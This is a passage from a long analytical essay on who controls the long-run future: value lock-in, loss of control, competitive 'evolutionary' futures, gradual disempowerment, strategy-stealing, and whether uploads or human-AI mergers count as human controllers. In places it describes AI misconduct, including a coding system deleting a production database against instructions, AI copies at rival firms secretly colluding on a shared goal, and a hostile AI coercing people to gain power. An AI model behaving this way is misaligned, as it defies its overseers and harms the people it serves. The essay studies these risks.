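A government wouldn't need all this on its first day. It could use ten secure years to make the next 20 secure, then use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, 5% in the next 20, 2.5% in the next 40, and so on. Its chance of lasting 17 such periods, or more than 1.3 million years, would be about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% in every period, the chance would be 17%. So a government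 that starts with a yearly risk of about 1% could still rule for an extremely long time if it keeps getting safer. The states in the Resilience article became less safe over their first two centuries.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the typical spread of possible values would shrink by about 18%, and most of what matters would still be undecided in 2100. He says he isn't confident that the events behind this estimate will occur. Much depends on whether there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of one starting within ten years at more than one in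 three.

### Hanson's doubts

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) criticises the version of these ideas in MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality produces neither a takeover nor stable values. Many immortal beings could go on competing, as bacteria do. Firms and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values change. Software doesn't age, but people keep altering it and it tends to "rot".

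Hanson is right that immortality isn't enough. Finnveden and colleagues themselves cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggested that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But their case also relies on resets, supervision and testing, which no firm or nation has been able to apply to its members. These methods are untried at anything like the necessary scale, so the history of firms is still a reason for doubt.

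Hanson also thinks the takeover scenario relies on one AI improving so fast that it outmatches everyone else, which he considers unlikely. The agreement among major powers that Finnveden and colleagues imagine doesn't require such an AI. MacAskill's expectation that a small lead could quickly become decisive is closer to the scenario Hanson doubts. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also treat aliens as the main exception to their argument, but a billion years of control would still be long enough to worry about.

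MacAskill wants institutions that limit competition between states, so that humanity has time to reflect before it settles anything permanently. Hanson's most useful objection is that any central power strong enough to do that might itself lock in its own values.

### Lasting, regaining and changing course

How long a ruler stays in power doesn't tell us whether the people excluded from power can get it back. Chinese emperors' reigns had a half-life of only ten years, but control usually passed to another emperor, and this went on for more than 2,100 years. Suppose rulers have a 0.1% yearly risk of losing control, and control returns to the public in one of ten such cases. Each ruler's control then has a half-life of 693 years, while the public's exclusion has a half-life of about 6,900 years.

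Definitions of loss of control disagree about whether recovery matters. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that this definition might already cover a coding system that wiped a production database against instructions. The 2025 definition in Bengio's report wouldn't cover it, because regaining control was easy.

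To sort such events, Stix and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, use severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
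- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in extinction. The review's chart uses the same damage estimate for both severity and persistence, so it can't show a disaster that was severe but brief.

Persistence in this sense also differs from recoverability. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, without standing the fallen ones back up. People might halt a dangerous system and still never regain the powers they had lost to it. The study leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain. Money would be a poor measure of it anyway, since people could grow richer while losing all say over civilisation.

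In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki proposed that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic means of restoring it. A temporary handover to AI isn't enough, and a low estimated chance of recovery doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. People with a 0.1% chance of regaining control each year have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years. Waiting can't prove permanence either, because people who haven't regained control by a given date might still do so later. Anyone who claims that disempowerment is permanent has to explain what would block every route to recovery. A population's habit of following good advice wouldn't do that, but an institution with uncontested dominance and loyal AI soldiers might.

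The holder may also lose the ability to change course. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that AI could let a country bind itself irrevocably, for example to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliation would hurt the country itself. Its leaders would then no longer control whether it retaliates. The zealot who has edited his own mind is harder to classify. His AIs would still obey a different order, but his subjects could no longer persuade him to give one, and neither could anyone else. He probably still counts as the controller, since nobody else has gained control.

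### An amendable charter over a thousand years

In Case 4, the citizens are in control now if their amendments to the AIs' charter work. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that the AIs begin to ignore amendments. If the citizens could never reverse this, they would have a 37% chance of still being in control after 1,000 years. If they could restore control after an average of 50 years, they would be in control about 95% of the time over the long run. Emergency powers to replace the AIs could therefore help them more than a large reduction in the yearly risk.

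Lasting control by the citizens wouldn't make the future predictable. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting. The charter would lock in who decides, but not what they decide. The citizens would control the year 2500 only as a continuing group. Today's voters would have little control over it, because their descendants could repeal whatever they pass.

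That group can also give its control away. If citizens can amend any clause, they can abolish the right to amend. If each 25-year generation has a 1% chance of abolishing it, the chance that one of them does within 1,000 years is about one in three. The charter could tell the AIs to reject that one amendment, which would take an option from living citizens but preserve all the others for later ones. But Hanson's worry applies, since AIs able to defy the voters on this amendment could probably defy them on others.

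The hardest test would come if the citizens wanted to replace the AIs altogether. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that aims to stay in power, obey the population and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology led the population to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of these aims by stepping down, disobeying the population or starting to manage what people believe. The citizens' control lasts through such a change only if the AIs would step down.

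## Recognising outcomes that nobody controls

It only makes sense to ask whether control will last if somebody has it, and in Case 3, the race between rival firms and states, nobody does. People living in such a future would find it hard to recognise, because a world that nobody controls can look much like one with a secret ruler, or one whose rulers aren't paying attention.

### Futures that competition decides

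In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The test is whether the outcome would have been persistently and significantly different if the dominant actors had been able to choose the world's course before the competition began.

Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. A given area of land feeds more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Over thousands of years, nearly all hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased, and most people probably wouldn't have chosen the change. The writer Jared Diamond called it the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi points out that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the decision and Stone Age people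 had no means of making it together.

Competition that somebody sets up for a purpose, such as an election, doesn't make a future evolutionary. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't either, as long as the dominant actors would have accepted it as a bargain at the start.

Evolutionary futures and uncontrolled futures overlap but are not the same. Competition might happen to produce something nearly everyone wanted, such as cheap clean energy, even though no one could have secured it by choosing it. That future would be uncontrolled, but it wouldn't be evolutionary, because people wanted it. Assadi accepts that a world government wouldn't necessarily prevent an evolutionary future. If the government could have stopped a ruinous race but didn't, it would have had control over the result even though almost no one would have chosen it.

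People today can often ignore competitive pressure. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. Most people now live far above subsistence, but population growth could end that if economic growth reaches a limit. Technology also changes too fast for the most competitive practices to spread before conditions change again, but they would have time to spread if invention slowed down.

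The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of this worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, people upload their minds and then start outsourcing mental skills. They hire one program for arithmetic, another for language and eventually one to manage their lives, because specialists do each job better. Anyone who keeps a whole mind gradually loses out, and the economy could end up full of intelligent structures, none of which is conscious. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious but spend all their time on drudgery because leisure puts them at a disadvantage.

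Bostrom points out that the losers in such a competition may survive but own a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose people who value leisure start with half of all wealth, and their rivals' wealth grows 2% a year faster. After 200 years the first group would own less than 2% of the total, even if they had grown richer the whole time.

### Three ways to prevent it

Bostrom concluded that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. A single country could not control it, because if it taxed efficient but joyless activity to protect its citizens' way of life, it would produce less than neighbours that didn't, and selection between countries would replace selection between people.

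Assadi is less strict and allows for three ways out. The most obvious is a world government, which could forcibly ban practices that benefit each competitor but harm everyone. Human political units have tended to grow, from bands to empires to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government could form by agreement, or one country could pull far enough ahead to conquer the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. A country that started at 15% and grew as much relative to the rest of the world as Britain did would reach about 76%. Even a country with 95% of world output might not be able to conquer rivals with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it far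 more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

Strong coordination could work without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. States find this harder because each hides its strengths from the others and can't easily commit to keeping its promises. States could deposit money that they would forfeit by cheating, or build robots together to enforce a treaty. But a 2015 programming contest showed how a partner might cheat. Contestants wrote software for nuclear weapons inspections that looked honest but wasn't, and the winning program could accept objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads.

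The remaining possibility is that defence has a strong advantage over attack, which would let groups ignore their competitors without being conquered. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life while farmers had no ships that could reach them. Groups of galaxies may become similarly isolated in the far future, when the expansion of the universe cuts them off from one another. Good defences would give each group control of its own territory, but no group would control the whole. Defences also wouldn't determine who gets unclaimed territory, so Bostrom's shrinking minority could keep its home and get almost none of the rest.

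Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, coordination or strong enough defence. If so, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as all three failing. Suppose there is a 60% chance that no world government forms, a 50% chance that coordination also fails, and a 50% chance that defence isn't strong enough either. The chance that all three fail is then 15%, or 13.5% if there is also a 10% chance that humans die out or AI systems seize power first. These inputs are guesses, but dismissing the possibility requires being very confident that at least one of the three will come about.

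### Losing control that nobody had

It may be normal for nobody to control the long-run future. Physics explains most of what happened ten billion years ago. Natural selection explains much of what happened on Earth ten million years ago, and the spread of customs and ideas explains much of what people did ten thousand years ago. None of these processes was directed at what came next. People now carry out enormous plans, such as eradicating smallpox, but someone in the 1870s is unlikely to have chosen nuclear weapons or climate change for her great-great-grandchildren.

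Some futurists expect that deliberate steering will one day shape the future more than these blind forces do, and they call this change the Choice Transition. It would require an agent or coalition with enough power, preferences about the long run, and the ability to anticipate new forces and act together. It wouldn't require a single ruler or unlimited power, and a well-informed democracy might manage it by spotting dangerous dynamics early and agreeing to avoid them. AI could help by improving forecasts and negotiations, or it could make competition so intense that nobody could pursue anything else.

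If this picture is right, much of the talk about losing control to AI is open to the objection that humanity can't lose something it never had. One reply, made by Chin and colleagues, is that humanity has had control, but this is hard to reconcile with the rise of farming.

A better reply is that people have other things to lose. They influence the future even if they can't choose it, and they control many smaller matters, such as who governs their country. They also have a chance of gaining control. A prisoner isn't free, but he still loses something important if a court cancels his release date. Likewise, if technology is about to let people choose their future for the first time, permanently losing that chance would be a great loss.

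The objection does show that human control isn't the default. If nobody is in control in 2100, that may just continue the present situation, but it may also be much worse, because people could have far less influence over what happens.

### When institutions stop needing people

People could lose influence this way without any AI system rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they have depended on human labour and thought. Voting and consumer choice matter too, but this dependence may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

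In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Firms supply coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay mainly because firms need their work. If AI does the work instead, human wishes will have less influence on what the economy produces. People might still get richer. If the economy grew twentyfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would double. Kulveit and colleagues call this combination of rising wealth and shrinking influence relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

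Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can create, select and pass on ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading without a healthy human population to sustain it.

States rely on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as partial examples of what happens when this reliance weakens. These states live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. AI profits could have the same effect on any state. The comparison isn't decisive, because Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and is still one. Institutions can apparently outlast some of the conditions that helped create them. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs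 them to work, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed almost nothing from them.

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty, but they come to depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them.

Gradual disempowerment describes how most people might lose influence, but not who, if anyone, would gain control. A few company owners or heads of state might choose the future, AI systems might, or competition might leave no one able to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment can happen without a deliberate scheme, but someone could still end up in control.

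### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios treat the public as passive onlookers. They include feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it. They also neglect conflict, even though workers have often fought new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Finally, the scenarios assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions.

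Jedlička proposes that a "social singularity" could come before any technological one. The mere expectation of extremely powerful AI could cause a political upheaval large enough to redirect or stop AI development. A forecast of disempowerment might then prevent the outcome it predicts.

Parts of the critique are unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolution, and explain why each would become less effective as AI replaced the people involved. They also propose ways to measure and resist the outcome, so they don't treat it as inevitable. The textile workers are a doubtful example for Jedlička, who concedes that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. Differences between countries may not help much either. A country can keep restricting AI only if the others agree to do the same or it can defend itself while falling behind. These are two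 of Assadi's three conditions.

The critique is stronger on timing. A strike works while employers still need the strikers, so people may have the most leverage before most of the harm has happened. If they see the harm coming, they could use that leverage early, and *Gradual Disempowerment* gives no strong reason to think they won't. But Jedlička doesn't show that they would succeed. He accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest. A successful revolt might not put anyone in control either. Jedlička notes that revolutions surprise even their participants, so a movement might prevent one future without being able to choose what replaces it.

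### Whether good values can compete

Joseph Carlsmith raised a further problem in a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?" Even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want, competition might favour owners with bad values. Carlsmith thinks that humans will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. For example, a parent might hire a security guard out of love for their children, even though the parent does none of the guarding. Human values might similarly remain competitive if AI did the work for them.

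The main argument that humans can keep their share of influence over the long-run future is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, a group of humans with similar resources and equally good AI can copy whatever a hostile AI does to gain influence. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips first needs money, energy and allies, and so do people with other goals. Suppose the hostile AI has 1% of the world's resources, and humans divide the rest among 99 groups of the same size. If every group copies the AI's strategy, then by symmetry each can expect about 1% of the influence over the long-run future, and humans together keep about 99%.

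Copying the AI's strategy can fail in several ways. People also care about the present, so they may invest less. If the AI has 1% of all resources and invests everything, while humans invest only a tenth of what they have, the AI makes 9% of the total investment. Small advantages also add up. If the AI's resources grew 1% a year faster than everyone else's, its share would rise from 1% to half in about 460 years. People need air and food, so an AI could threaten them with a plague that wouldn't harm the AI. It could also threaten to destroy everything unless it got half, and anyone who cares about the world would find that threat hard to copy. Some people also won't lie or cause suffering, even to win.

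Carlsmith worries most about what he calls locusts, agents that want only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy for anything else couldn't do the same without destroying what they wanted to use. Two ordinary rivals in a wasteful race would both prefer to slow down, so they could agree to do so, but locusts don't want to slow down. Stopping them might require someone with the power to forbid certain values or limit settlement of space. Carlsmith finds that power frightening too, but he thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of it.

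This depends partly on physics, including whether defence beats attack in space. A commenter on the talk puts the chance that it does at about 80%, and so estimates that leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is wary of people who are confident about space warfare.

A victory for locusts wouldn't necessarily put anyone in control. If one swarm could use its galaxies differently without losing them, it would control them, even if it never wanted to. But if any swarm that paused would lose its territory to another, no swarm would have a real choice. Successful strategy-stealing doesn't guarantee that humans are in control either. It preserves their share of influence, but if that share is split among 99 groups with 1% each, they might still be unable to choose a future together.

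### Nobody, or somebody unnoticed

We can test whether nobody controls a future by asking what would happen if one of the participants tried to change its course.

| Situation | Result of trying to change course | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | A rival takes the participant's place, and the outcome stays much the same | Those who hold back lose ground, and no joint attempt to stop has held |
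| Hidden controller | The outcome changes if one particular party acts | That party can rewrite the rules or cut off something every rival needs |
| Shared control | The outcome changes only if several parties act together | They have kept costly agreements before |
| Negligent controller | The outcome would change, but the party doesn't try | It has an effective power that it leaves unused |

None of this evidence is conclusive. Somebody profits from almost any race, so profit alone doesn't reveal a hidden controller. It is stronger evidence if one party keeps escaping pressures that constrain everyone else. In Case 3, the rivals' AI systems might be the hidden controller if they secretly shared a goal, like the copies of Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Investigators could look for decisions that hurt each system's own owner but fit a common pattern.

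Shared control requires more than a common wish to stop. Suppose a pause works only if all ten powers keep it, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The pause would hold only 35% of the time. If each had a 99% chance, it would hold 90% of the time, and it would be reasonable to say that the ten could choose to stop together.

Whether failing to use a power is negligent depends on what using it would achieve. If a government could ban AI managers and survive the ban, it controls that part of the race even if it does nothing. But if rivals would overrun it within a year, it can't steer the future with a ban. To have control, the government must also be able to find out what its options would lead to.

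Case 3 has no controller by stipulation, but a real race might be harder to classify, because whether anyone controlled it could change over time. In the early years, a few leading states might be able to stop it by agreement, in which case they would share control but neglect to use it. Ten years later, their economies might depend so heavily on AI, and so many new competitors might have joined, that no agreement could work and nobody would control the race.

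### Human extinction

If humans die out and leave no successor, nobody controls the future afterwards. Assadi keeps extinction separate from evolutionary futures because failures to cooperate contribute to nearly every extinction risk, so a category that included extinction would cover almost every catastrophe. Even protection against asteroids has this cooperation problem, since each country benefits whether or not it pays. Bostrom similarly distinguishes sudden disasters from his slower scenarios, in which intelligent systems carry on without anything we value.

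Extinction still counts as an outcome that nobody controls, but it belongs in a separate category because no one is left who could gain control later. Competing agents that can't steer the future today might still learn to cooperate. If AI systems survive humanity, the future isn't empty, and its classification depends on whether any of them can steer it.

Whoever causes human extinction may have controlled the long-run future beforehand. Suppose one person has a plague that would kill everyone, and humanity is otherwise safe. She controls whether humans survive, and releasing the plague would settle the long-run future even though nobody would control it afterwards. Suppose instead that eight groups have such a plague, and each has an independent 5% chance of releasing it. If one group decides never to use its plague, the chance that the other seven also refrain is only about 70%. No single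 group controls whether humans survive, because each could guarantee extinction but not survival.

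## Placing uploads, enhanced humans and human-AI mergers

Suppose a plague killed every biological human, but a few hundred people had already copied their minds into computers, and the copies went on to settle the galaxy. Whether humans or AIs controlled that future would depend on whether the copies counted as humans or AIs. The same question comes up without a catastrophe in Case 5, where an uploaded ruler governs through copies of himself.

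### Four kinds of being

A whole-brain emulation is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain. People often call an emulation of a person an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

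An imitation AI learns to act like one person from records of what that person said and did. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could copy the person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

An enhanced human is a person who gains new abilities through biological means, such as gene editing or drugs, or electronics, such as a brain implant. A human-AI pair is a person and an AI that work so closely together that their decisions come from both. Vance's *The Merge* describes Elon Musk's belief that humans and machines will eventually become one.

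### Emulation and implants in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a fly's. In March 2026 the head of Eon Systems, an American startup, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company had connected an existing model of a fly's 139,255 brain neurons to a simulated body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that little of the behaviour came from the brain model. The model selected commands such as "go forward", and separate, existing walking software moved the legs. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty and eat when it found sugar would have produced much the same video. In *The digital sphinx*, researchers made a similar point by connecting a model of a worm's brain to a simulated fly body and training the link until the fly walked.

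Maps of the brain's wiring are improving faster. In September 2026 a team including Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that it contains 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping costs have fallen from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. To meet the $100 billion budget that *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) uses for a human map, the cost would have to fall to about $1.16 per neuron. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva. Even a perfect map would not show how the neurons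 behave, and no method can yet record individual signals from nearly every neuron in any animal's brain at once.

Stanford University announced a less detailed approach on 2 November. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that researchers plan to train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such imaging can't pick out single neurons, so the model would be closer to an imitation than an emulation, and it would imitate people in general instead of one person.

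Some patients already have brain implants. On 13 March, China approved a device that restores some hand movement after spinal cord injuries in the neck, according to Conventus Law's *China Clears World’s First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use*. Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports 32 cases in the device's clinical trial. In *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, Constantin (2026) describes a man with a paralysing disease who used an implant to speak every day for two years. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Musk's company Neuralink received permission in November for a later-stage American trial, after implanting devices in more than 30 people.

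In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) warns that studies are small and the safety evidence is fragmented. These devices substitute for abilities patients have lost but don't make healthy people cleverer, so a ruler with an electronically enhanced mind is still hypothetical.

### Four ways to count as human

There are at least four criteria for calling a controller human. *Biological substrate* requires that a living human brain makes the decisions. *Descent from a human life* requires that the controller came about by altering or copying a particular human. *Psychological continuity* requires that its memories, intentions and character carry on from that human's, with each stage causing the next. *Human-like values* requires that it cares about roughly what people care about.

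| Controller | Biological substrate | Descent from a human life | Psychological continuity | Human-like values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologically enhanced person | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the changes are gradual | Usually |
| Person with a brain implant | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if the changes are gradual | Usually |
| Faithful upload | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes, at first |
| Imitation AI | No | Only through records | Probably not | As far as the imitation holds |
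| Human-AI pair | Human part only | Human part only | Human part only | Depends on both parts |
| Kind AI built from scratch | No | No | No | Yes |

A modestly enhanced person easily passes all four tests. An upload fails the first and passes the second. Whether it passes the third depends on which side is right in an old dispute about personal identity.

The values criterion gives strange results for ordinary humans and AIs. It would count a kind AI as a human controller but might not count a sadistic human dictator. Forethought suggests that people who become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadists or psychopaths, so the criterion might exclude the human rulers people fear most.

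Descent is harder to define for an imitation AI. If learning from a person's records counts as descent, almost every language model descends from the millions of people whose writing it learned from. Requiring a copy of the brain avoids this, but some cases are still unclear. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Mind Uploading* (2014), considers "reconstructive uploading", in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds a dead person's mind from brain scans, videos, writings and other people's memories. He thinks that with enough detail the result might be close to a working duplicate.

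### Whether an upload is the same person

Chalmers gives an argument on each side. In one, engineers upload Dave without damaging his brain, leaving two beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends, so DigiDave isn't Dave. But it is then hard to see why DigiDave would be Dave if the engineers had destroyed the original brain.

Now suppose that every month engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain with circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months, no biological brain is left. It is hard to believe that any single month's work killed Dave, so the final system seems to be Dave. Replacing his brain faster, even within seconds, doesn't seem to make a difference in principle, which suggests that he would survive an instant upload too.

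The two conclusions contradict each other. Someone who thinks people survive uploading can answer the first argument by treating the upload as a split, in which Dave survives as both beings without being identical to either. Someone who thinks people don't survive can answer the second by arguing that Dave survives only because of the intermediate stages, which an instant upload skips. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before having his own brain destroyed. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive teleportation that rebuilt them from new matter, and 31% towards the view that they would die.

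Sorting futures doesn't require an answer to all of this. Even if DigiDave isn't Dave, he might be human in the way that Dave's identical twin would be.

The replacement story is also a reason not to classify rulers by biological substrate alone. If a ruler's brain were replaced in this way, less than half of it would be biological after the 51st month. A criterion that required a mostly biological brain would then reclassify his government as AI rule, although he would make the same decisions as he would have without the replacement.

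### A ruler with many copies

Forethought imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate his personality closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Either version might rule indefinitely, so the difference matters little to how long a dictatorship could last, but it matters a great deal to whether a human or an AI is in control. Judged by descent, the upload's rule is a human dictatorship, while the imitation's might be an AI dictatorship. The two might also behave differently in situations Stalin's records don't cover, because the imitation would have to fill those gaps with something else.

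In Case 5, the upload version, the copies start out identical, so theories of identity might determine whether they are one controller. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, distinguishes a type, such as a novel, from its tokens, the individual printed copies, and argues that uploading preserves the type but not the token. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract thing that can have many instances, as a book can have many copies.

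Copies of an upload form a single controller if they can reach a decision together and carry it out. Being the same type isn't enough, just as two copies of an AI model that work for rival firms aren't one controller. One copy that controlled the army could rule the rest, even though they were identical when they started.

Suppose ten copies of an uploaded ruler each run a ministry, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of turning against the ruler's programme. After ten years, the chance that all ten still support it is about 13%, but the chance that at least six do is about 98%. The copies could therefore act together for much longer under majority voting than under a unanimity rule, which would soon deadlock them. After 34 years, each copy would have about a 50% chance of having turned against the programme. If the ten then voted to abandon it and all obeyed the vote, they would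 still be one controller, but with different aims. If they split into armed factions, control would be divided among several uploads or held by nobody.

Regularly resetting the copies to a saved original would limit this drift, but whoever kept the saved file and decided when to reset the copies would have power over all the ministers. An engineer in that role might be the real controller.

If the original ruler's body survived, the constitution might recognise only the biological man as head of state. If the police obeyed the copies in a disagreement, he would have formal authority while the copies had effective control.

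### Rulers who rewrite themselves

Uploads could edit their own minds far more precisely than people can today. Chalmers thinks that a person would survive a complete redesign of their mind if it happened one part at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. But if each upgrade preserves 95% of a ruler's memories and character, less than half of the original remains after 14 upgrades, and about 8% after 50. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished psychological *connectedness*, which is direct, from *continuity*, which needs only an overlapping chain of connections. After 50 upgrades, the ruler would still be continuous with the man who seized power, but barely connected to him.

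The original seizure of power would still be a human takeover, because the person who carried it out was human at the time, but a human might not be in control 50 upgrades later. The same history could therefore be classified as a human takeover but not as a human-controlled long-run future.

It also matters who chose the upgrades. If the ruler understood each one and could have refused it, his later selves would be part of the future he chose. But if AI tools designed the upgrades and he couldn't predict what he would want afterwards, the tools might in effect determine who rules next. In an example from Forethought, the ruler makes himself want to obey a religious teacher and want to keep that desire. The teacher would then control whatever the ruler controlled, as long as the teacher could still give orders.

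### Which part of a pair decides

In a loosely connected human-AI pair, as with a president and her adviser, the one in control is the one that gets its way when they would choose differently. If a speech implant produces a word its user didn't intend, he can correct it, so he still decides what he says. A more advanced implant that finished his thoughts would be harder to correct, since he might not remember what he had been about to think.

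Checking who prevails in disagreements becomes a weaker test of control as a person and an AI become more integrated, partly because they disagree less. Suppose they initially disagree on 200 of every 1,000 decisions and the person gets her way in 150 of them, so she clearly has more control than the AI. If they later disagree only once in 1,000 decisions, that one case shows very little about who is in control. They may agree because the AI has learned what she wants, or because its recommendations have changed what she wants.

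To learn how a merged person and AI came to agree, investigators could ask each of them the same 100 questions before connecting them. Suppose the two disagree on 40, and years later they agree on all of them. If the person moved to the AI's original answer on 35 of the 40, the AI probably shaped the pair more than she did. This still wouldn't prove that the AI controls the pair, because she might have changed her mind for good reasons.

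Eventually the person and the AI may not make separate choices that can be compared. If she keeps half her memories in the AI, disconnecting it would show what an injured person wants, not what the human part had been contributing. The AI might not work alone either, if it relied on her brain to set its goals. The pair would then be a single controller with human and artificial parts, and asking which part was in charge would make no more sense than asking which half of an ordinary brain is.

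### Three ways to treat the blurred cases

The simplest solution is to stipulate one criterion. Biological substrate is fairly easy to check, but it would turn Case 5 into AI rule on the day of the upload, even if the ruler's policies and enemies stayed the same. Descent keeps Case 5 in the human category, but it would also count a ruler as human after any amount of self-modification. Psychological continuity can exclude a ruler who has changed too much, but it requires an arbitrary cut-off and a disputed theory of personal identity. The values criterion sounds closest to what many people care about, but under it, rule by a kind enough AI would by definition not count as AI rule.

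A new category, such as "hybrid", avoids forcing these cases into the wrong group. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* shows why this is appealing, since it describes an uploaded human as both dangerously powerful and "in a sense" an aligned or mostly aligned AGI. But the new category replaces one vague border with two. For example, a controller might count as human if at least 90% of the original person remains and as an AI if less than 10% does. If each upgrade keeps 95% of what remains of the original person, the ruler becomes a hybrid at the third upgrade and an AI at the 45th. The category would also group Case 5's dictatorship with a democracy whose citizens all had AI implants. If most people eventually had such implants, nearly every future would count as hybrid.

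The last option is to drop the line between humans and AIs and ask a different question, such as whether the controller has moral standing, meaning that its interests matter morally. For many people this depends on whether it is conscious. Chalmers thinks a perfect upload would be conscious, and argues for this by imagining gradual replacement. If Dave's consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to vanish when a single tiny part changed, or fade while he still behaved normally and insisted that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both implausible. But philosophers who believe consciousness is essentially biological disagree, and nobody has a direct test for consciousness. Moral standing also doesn't settle who should rule. If the dictator in Case 5 is conscious, his suffering matters, but that gives him no right to govern anyone.

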